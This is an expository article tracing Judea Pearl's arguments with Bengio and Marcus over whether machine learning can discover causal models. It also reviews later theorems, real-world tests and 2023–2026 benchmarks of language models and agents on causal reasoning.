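In a Twitter thread in November 2020, Pearl called causal discovery with neural networks ambitious but possible. Pearl (2021) revised the blog post for a journal as *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* and added a short account of the emails. He now asked whether causal reasoning is a variant of traditional machine learning, "perhaps as a special kind of 'inductive bias'", or whether machine learning is a supplement to causal inference. He cited "Toward Causal Representation Learning", the joint programme by Schölkopf, Bengio and colleagues,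 for the first view and took the second himself.

Pearl's reason was that researchers already know from causal inference which features of the world make a given causal structure easier or harder to discover, and that this knowledge should guide the search even when a machine does the searching. He defined a needle as a causal model that can answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. In 2020 he had called finding one without having seen one before "close to impossible", and he now called it "probably impossible".

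This was a little unfair to the paper he cited, which already used causal theory, much of it Pearl's, to decide what to look for and what data would help. Pearl's question is largely about which field should count as the foundation, which no experiment can settle. His claim about the needle is easier to test. If systems with only generic assumptions regularly recovered causal variables from realistic data, it would be hard to maintain that people have to supply a detailed model first, though researchers would still need causal theory to check the result.

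In a more speculative footnote to the revision, Pearl suggested that the human conception of the world may be an accident of past catastrophes, such as meteorite storms or volcanic eruptions. If so, he argued, no machine could rediscover it, because the sense data from those events no longer exist. This doesn't follow, since a machine could reach the same concepts by another route. An AI of the kind Bengio described, which goes beyond human theories, might not need them at all.

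### Pearl and Marcus compared

Marcus had meanwhile put a similar case to Bengio when they debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019. Bengio's recommended readings on the organiser's page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, included his causal paper on adaptation speed. According to Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus later described the question as whether big data and deep learning alone are enough for artificial general intelligence. The two disagreed less than this suggests. In *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, Smith (2020) found that they shared common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, and differed over terminology and history.

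Bengio and Marcus disagreed partly about what counts as deep learning. Bengio talked about networks that could pass variables by name, which Marcus regarded as a standard technique of symbol manipulation. As in his emails with Pearl, Bengio was willing to adopt much of what his critic wanted, but he saw it as an extension of deep learning.

Marcus's main argument was about symbols. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) illustrates it with a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. Given 1111, the network typically answers 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. People quickly see that the output equals the input, and they apply this rule to any number. Marcus argued that a system needs operations over variables to do this reliably. In algebra, for example, y = x + 2 holds for every x, including values that nobody has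 tried.

This is a different problem from Pearl's. Adding odd numbers to the training data could teach the network to copy the last digit, but no amount of further observation would settle the direction of the arrow between X and Y. The remedies also differ. A symbolic rule that predicts a storm from a barometer reading may hold for every reading without predicting what happens if someone pushes the needle. A structural causal model could use neural networks as its functions, and would then distinguish seeing from doing even if those networks made mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

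A structural causal model has explicit variables, and do(X=x) is an operation on them, so Pearl's template would provide some of the symbolic machinery that Marcus wanted. Marcus also cited Pearl on causality in *Deep Learning* (2018), his critique of the field. His example was height and vocabulary, which are correlated across the population because children grow as they learn more words, although growing taller doesn't cause anyone to learn words. He wrote that deep learning can easily learn the correlation but has no built-in way to represent where it comes from.

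For Marcus, however, causality was one item on a long list. In a debate with LeCun in 2017, he had proposed ten things that might have to be innate in an AI system, including representations of objects, operations over variables and cost-benefit analysis. LeCun answered that none of them had to be innate. Marcus relied mostly on cognitive science, such as his finding that seven-month-old infants recognise the pattern in "la ta ta" when they hear it in new syllables. This is evidence about how humans learn, and machines might learn differently. Marcus acknowledged that nobody had systematically searched for the innate knowledge that would help most across different problems. Pearl's central claim does not depend on such a search, because it concerns what any learner can infer from a given kind of data, but his claims about inborn templates in babies are as uncertain as Marcus's list.

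Pearl and Marcus also responded differently to the idea that evolution is a kind of learning from data. Pearl accepted it for the sake of argument and replied that engineers can't wait that long. Marcus objected that it stretches the word "learning" to cover everything. He thought evolution builds prior knowledge into animals and so can't be an alternative to it.

Marcus was "quite sympathetic" to Bengio's attempt to extract causal relationships from changing distributions, but he didn't think it would be enough. He wanted systems with a large store of abstract knowledge and detailed internal models of the world. One of his examples showed a single early language model, GPT-2 from 2019, failing to keep track of a situation. When asked where to find clothes that someone had left at the dry cleaner's, it answered "at my mom's house".

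On 23 December 2020, a year after the Montreal debate, Marcus moderated an online sequel, *AI DEBATE 2* (2020), with sixteen speakers. Bengio did not attend, but Pearl gave a three-minute talk and later published a longer version, *The Domestication of Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2020). In it he called for a hybrid system that supplements data with domain knowledge, common sense, concepts passed on by culture and "our innate causal templates", which was close to what Marcus wanted. Pearl also said that "we are sitting on a gold mine". A news report, reprinted by the Michael Dukakis Institute as *AI Debate 2*, took this to mean deep learning, but Pearl's script shows that he meant the tools of causal inference.

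Pearl and Marcus both used the phrase "deep understanding" for what AI lacked. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis used it to mean the ability to look at any scenario and answer a journalist's questions: who, what, where, why, when and how. Pearl defined it as the ability to answer questions at all three levels of the ladder of causation. By his definition, a complete model of the drug, hypertension and survival has deep understanding of those three variables. The model would fail Marcus's test because it contains no information about what a patient or a hospital is.

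## Attempts to learn causal structure, and Pearl on language models, 2021 to 2026

Pearl thought that a learner probably couldn't find a causal model without already knowing what one looks like. An early result showed that a system must make some assumptions to recover causal variables from raw data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can separate the independent factors behind a set of images without assumptions about both the models and the data. For example, suppose two independent factors each follow the standard bell curve. Rotating them through 45 degrees gives two new factors, each an equal mixture of the old ones, with the same joint distribution. Either pair could have generated the images, so it is impossible to tell from the images alone which pair did.

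### Expressing a causal model and learning one

Neural networks can approximate practically any function. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee, Bengio and Bareinboim (2021) examined whether this means a large enough network can learn any causal model from data that the causal model generates. They defined a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks and whose noise terms are random numbers between 0 and 1. They proved that for every causal model without loops whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three levels of the ladder of causation.

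But training on observations finds only a network that reproduces them, and many different networks can do that, as in the earlier two-variable example. Xia and colleagues proved that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies. For almost every true model, some neural causal model matches all the observations but gets the effect of an intervention wrong.

Their remedy is to build a causal graph into the network, which they call an inductive bias. The graph fixes which variables feed into each function and which functions share a noise term. To answer a question about an intervention, their algorithm trains two copies of the network. Both must fit the observations, but one minimizes its estimate of the effect and the other maximizes it. If the two estimates agree, the effect is identifiable and the algorithm reports it.

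In the earlier drug example, suppose that in the graph hypertension affects both treatment and survival, and no hidden factor affects both. Both copies then give the same answer, that 25% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug. If the graph allows a hidden common cause of treatment and survival, the answers can range from 21.5% to 92.5%. In the records, 21.5% of all patients took the drug and survived, but the records don't show how many of the 71% who went without it would have survived if they had taken it.

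With perfect training and unlimited data, the algorithm gives an answer exactly when the graph and the observations determine one. So gradient descent can in principle do the work of Pearl's inference engine. The graph still has to come from people or a separate causal discovery method.

### A theorem about recovering the variables

Xia and colleagues started from known variables. Bengio and other collaborators proved that interventions can also reveal variables that nobody has specified. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, wrote each observation as

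x = g(z₁, …, z_d)

where x could be an image, the z's are the unknown causal variables and g is an unknown function. Their theorem about an intervention on one variable, zᵢ, makes three assumptions:

- The causal variables vary in every direction, meaning that the set of values they take contains a small d-dimensional ball.
- The function g is a polynomial of finite degree p. Its matrix of coefficients has full column rank, which guarantees that different values of the variables produce different observations.
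- The intervention holds zᵢ at a constant value, while the other d − 1 variables still vary in every direction.

The learner trains an encoder with d outputs and a matching decoder. The decoder must also be a polynomial of degree p, the reconstruction must be perfect, and the encoder's outputs must vary in every direction. In addition, one output, ẑₖ, must stay constant across all the data from the intervention. The theorem is that any solution then satisfies

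ẑₖ = e zᵢ + b

for some constants e and b, where e is not zero.

The proof first shows that each output is a weighted sum of the causal variables plus a constant. With a single variable z and p = 2, perfect reconstruction implies that both ẑ and ẑ² are at most quadratic in z. If ẑ were quadratic, ẑ² would have degree four, so ẑ must be linear. The intervention then removes the unwanted variables from the sum. For example, if ẑ₁ = 2z₁ + 3z₂ + 1 and the intervention holds z₁ at 5, ẑ₁ still varies with z₂, which violates the requirement that ẑ₁ stay constant. The weight on z₂ must therefore be zero.

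The scale, sign and zero point of the recovered variable remain unknown, as with a temperature recorded in unknown units. With one intervention on each variable, the learner can recover all the variables, but not their original order. The observations must be grouped by intervention, but they don't have to be labeled with the variable that was fixed or its value.

The theorem also does not determine the arrows between the variables. It makes no assumption about the causal graph, and the proof would work just as well if someone had merely selected the images in which zᵢ happened to have a certain value.

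When Ahuja and colleagues generated data that met the assumptions, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the true ones. They also tried computer-generated images of two balls, where g is not a polynomial. There the correlation was 0.33 to 0.43 with one intervention per coordinate and 0.77 to 0.88 with five. This fits another of their theorems, which covers more general functions but needs many interventions on each variable.

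These assumptions are domain-general, as the 2021 research programme had hoped, but they are demanding, because someone must be able to hold each causal variable fixed, one at a time, before anyone knows what the variables are. Learning from observations alone sometimes works better in practice than the theory guarantees. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a sufficiently flexible encoder can erase the true causal structure and still satisfy the training objective, but in the paper's experiments, training tended to recover that structure.

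### Tests on real systems

Researchers had mostly tested such methods on synthetic data that fitted each method's own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used data from a light tunnel, a chamber with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters, several light sensors and a camera. The experimenters control five settings: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A method succeeds if it recovers these settings from the images and sensor readings. An ordinary network trained with the true settings as labels could recover them from the images, so the images contain the necessary information.

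The researchers tried three methods. One of them, contrastive causal representation learning, uses data from interventions. Given 60,000 real images from six conditions, it found variables whose average correlation with the true settings was 0.29, compared with 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. On the real images, it also produced a very different causal graph each time the researchers restarted training.

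A method that compares several views of the same scene recovered the light's colours but not the filter angles, even when one view was a sensor's direct reading of the angle. The last method, CITRIS, learns from sequences and a record of which setting the experimenters changed at each step. The variables it learned scored 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, where 1 is perfect.

The contrastive method's drop from 0.89 to 0.29 suggests that it can't handle the noise of a real camera and light source, which its assumptions exclude. The other two methods did about as badly on simulated data, and Gamella and colleagues couldn't rule out problems with training or network design. Because they had chosen the causal relations among the five settings, they tested only how the methods handled the step from settings to images. The results are good evidence that the methods weren't ready for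 even a simple real system, but they don't contradict the theorems, which assume ideal training and unlimited data.

Recovering the tunnel's causal graph is hard even when the variables are known. In *CausalArena* (2026), the GIES algorithm used both observations and interventions and found 72% of the true arrows, but only 42% of the arrows it proposed were correct. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results on two tunnel tasks from a network trained only on synthetic causal systems. The network learned causal discovery from examples, but its designers chose those examples and so had in effect shown it what to look for.

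Biology offers real interventions, because laboratories can alter the activity of individual genes. However, *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) points out that experiments usually alter only a small subset of genes, so the assumption that every causal variable is intervened on rarely holds. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) nevertheless reports better predictions for alterations absent from its model's training data. Such predictions are useful, but they don't prove that the model has found the true causal variables.

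### Pearl changes his view of text

Bengio had used the term "inductive bias" for Pearl's template in 2020, and Xia and colleagues used it for a causal graph. In *Causal Inference (CI)* (2023), a review of the year 2022, Pearl objected to attempts to "dismiss" causal inference as a kind of inductive bias, and linked to a recorded talk as an example. He didn't want the phrase to replace the tools of causal inference, and he wrote that the ladder of causation shows what information a learner would need beyond the data. "The Causal-Neural Connection" largely avoids this problem, because its inductive bias is an explicit graph and the paper proves which questions the graph lets a network answer.

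Later that year Pearl revised a more basic claim. He and Mackenzie had written in 2018 that AI was still on the lowest level of the ladder. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* whether this was still true, Pearl replied that it had changed with ChatGPT and GPT-4. He had not considered that the training text might itself contain causal information, which a program could cite without having seen the underlying data.

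In the two-variable example, a reader could reject the model in which Y causes X after reading a single sentence, such as a report that someone set X to 1 in several hundred cases and Y was 1 in 80% of them. The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, because it applies to learners that have only observations of the variables.

Pearl had tested ChatGPT on an example from his book with Mackenzie. A captain signals, two soldiers fire and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first went off on tangents, remarking for example that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, and once it had the information that each soldier always fires on the signal and that one shot is enough to kill, it answered correctly that the second soldier's shot would still have killed him. Pearl gave the answer an A+. Since the puzzle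 and its solution had been in print for five years, the test can't show whether ChatGPT reasoned its way to the answer or recalled it. Pearl thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on a problem with the same structure about inoculations.

He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He said a program that has played many games of chess can learn which of two moves is more likely to win, but can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried, or work out what would happen if it combined two actions. He was right that the results of separate actions don't determine the result of combining them. If each of two drugs raises recovery from 50% to 60%, taking both might raise it to 70%, or lower it to 20% if they interact badly. His remark about untried moves is too strong for real programs, which routinely evaluate positions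 that are new to them by generalising from similar ones. This often works but isn't guaranteed to.

Pearl also told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had slowed progress towards general AI, because resources would go into language models instead of "the correct way of doing AI". The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't support this forecast, because language models are trained on reports of other people's experiments and can run their own when they work as agents. Whether they learn to use this information well is an empirical question.

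### Language models on causal questions

CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, generates yes-or-no questions at all three levels of Pearl's ladder. Each question describes a small causal model and states some probabilities. Early language models scored slightly above chance, and recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%. But Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that many of the questions have shortcuts. For example, a model can answer most questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. A simple statistical classifier using only superficial features of the questions reached 87%.

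They then deleted the description of the causal graph and the background conditions, which a formal solution requires. Across five leading models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities that the calculation needs, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing.

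High scores on CLadder are therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned its patterns from copies of the questions in their training data, which is plausible but hard to check. The low scores on CounterBench are also hard to interpret. The simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, got 79.1% on CounterBench, which therefore seems to have superficial patterns too. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models to trace the consequences of a hypothetical change in their own words instead of answering yes or no. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62, well short of full marks.

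### Agents that run experiments

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let language models choose their own experiments to investigate simulated systems. When the researchers specified the causal question, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% on simple yes-or-no questions in one or more set-ups. On a harder set that included decisions with side effects, the best agent scored 94%, close to the 96% of a specialised causal learning algorithm. So some language models can collect and interpret interventional evidence when given the causal question.

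The models did much worse when they had to decide what to test. In the repair task, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has fallen, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why. It can change any of about 25 controls, and each experiment returns data on 400 units. The researchers assigned the causal role of each control at random, so the agent can't rely on what it learned about greenhouses in training. To pass, it must recommend a change that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

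The results depended heavily on the hidden causal structure. The table shows how often each model recommended a change that worked, whether or not it explained the causes correctly. The figures for the two GPT models come from 18 attempts per row, so they are rough.

| Hidden structure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
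| The correlation suggests the wrong direction of change | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is relevant to Pearl's remark about combined actions. An agent that can experiment can try two controls together instead of having to infer their combined effect. But the agents rarely found repairs that had to address two separate causes.

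A short script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them repaired 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. Poor record-keeping may also explain some of the agents' failures, because they normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When they could see the whole history, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, although GPT-6.1 Sol's did not change. Chen and colleagues say that it would take further controlled experiments to separate weak causal reasoning from weak statistics or poor search.

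Another benchmark, *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agents often succeed without understanding why. It asked 30 models to design drones that would survive a mission, using up to ten rounds of trials with 200 drones in all. In some versions, a working antenna helps the enemy detect the drone, so most of the survivors have damaged antennas. An agent that sees only the survivors may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes the drone less likely to survive. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved 68.0% survival, compared with a possible 78% to 85%. Agents' written explanations earned any credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions, and even winning designs rarely came with a correct explanation. More reasoning time did not consistently improve results.

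These results support Pearl's view that language models are still poor at building causal models of unfamiliar systems. But they don't rule out that further scaling would fix this, since each benchmark tested only the models available at the time.

Many of these agents can also write and run programs. This makes them hybrids of the broad kind that Marcus recommended, because ordinary code performs exact operations on variables. On ACED's harder questions, access to code raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 64% to 77% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 80% to 61%. Agents had only four turns per question, and some used too many of them on programming.
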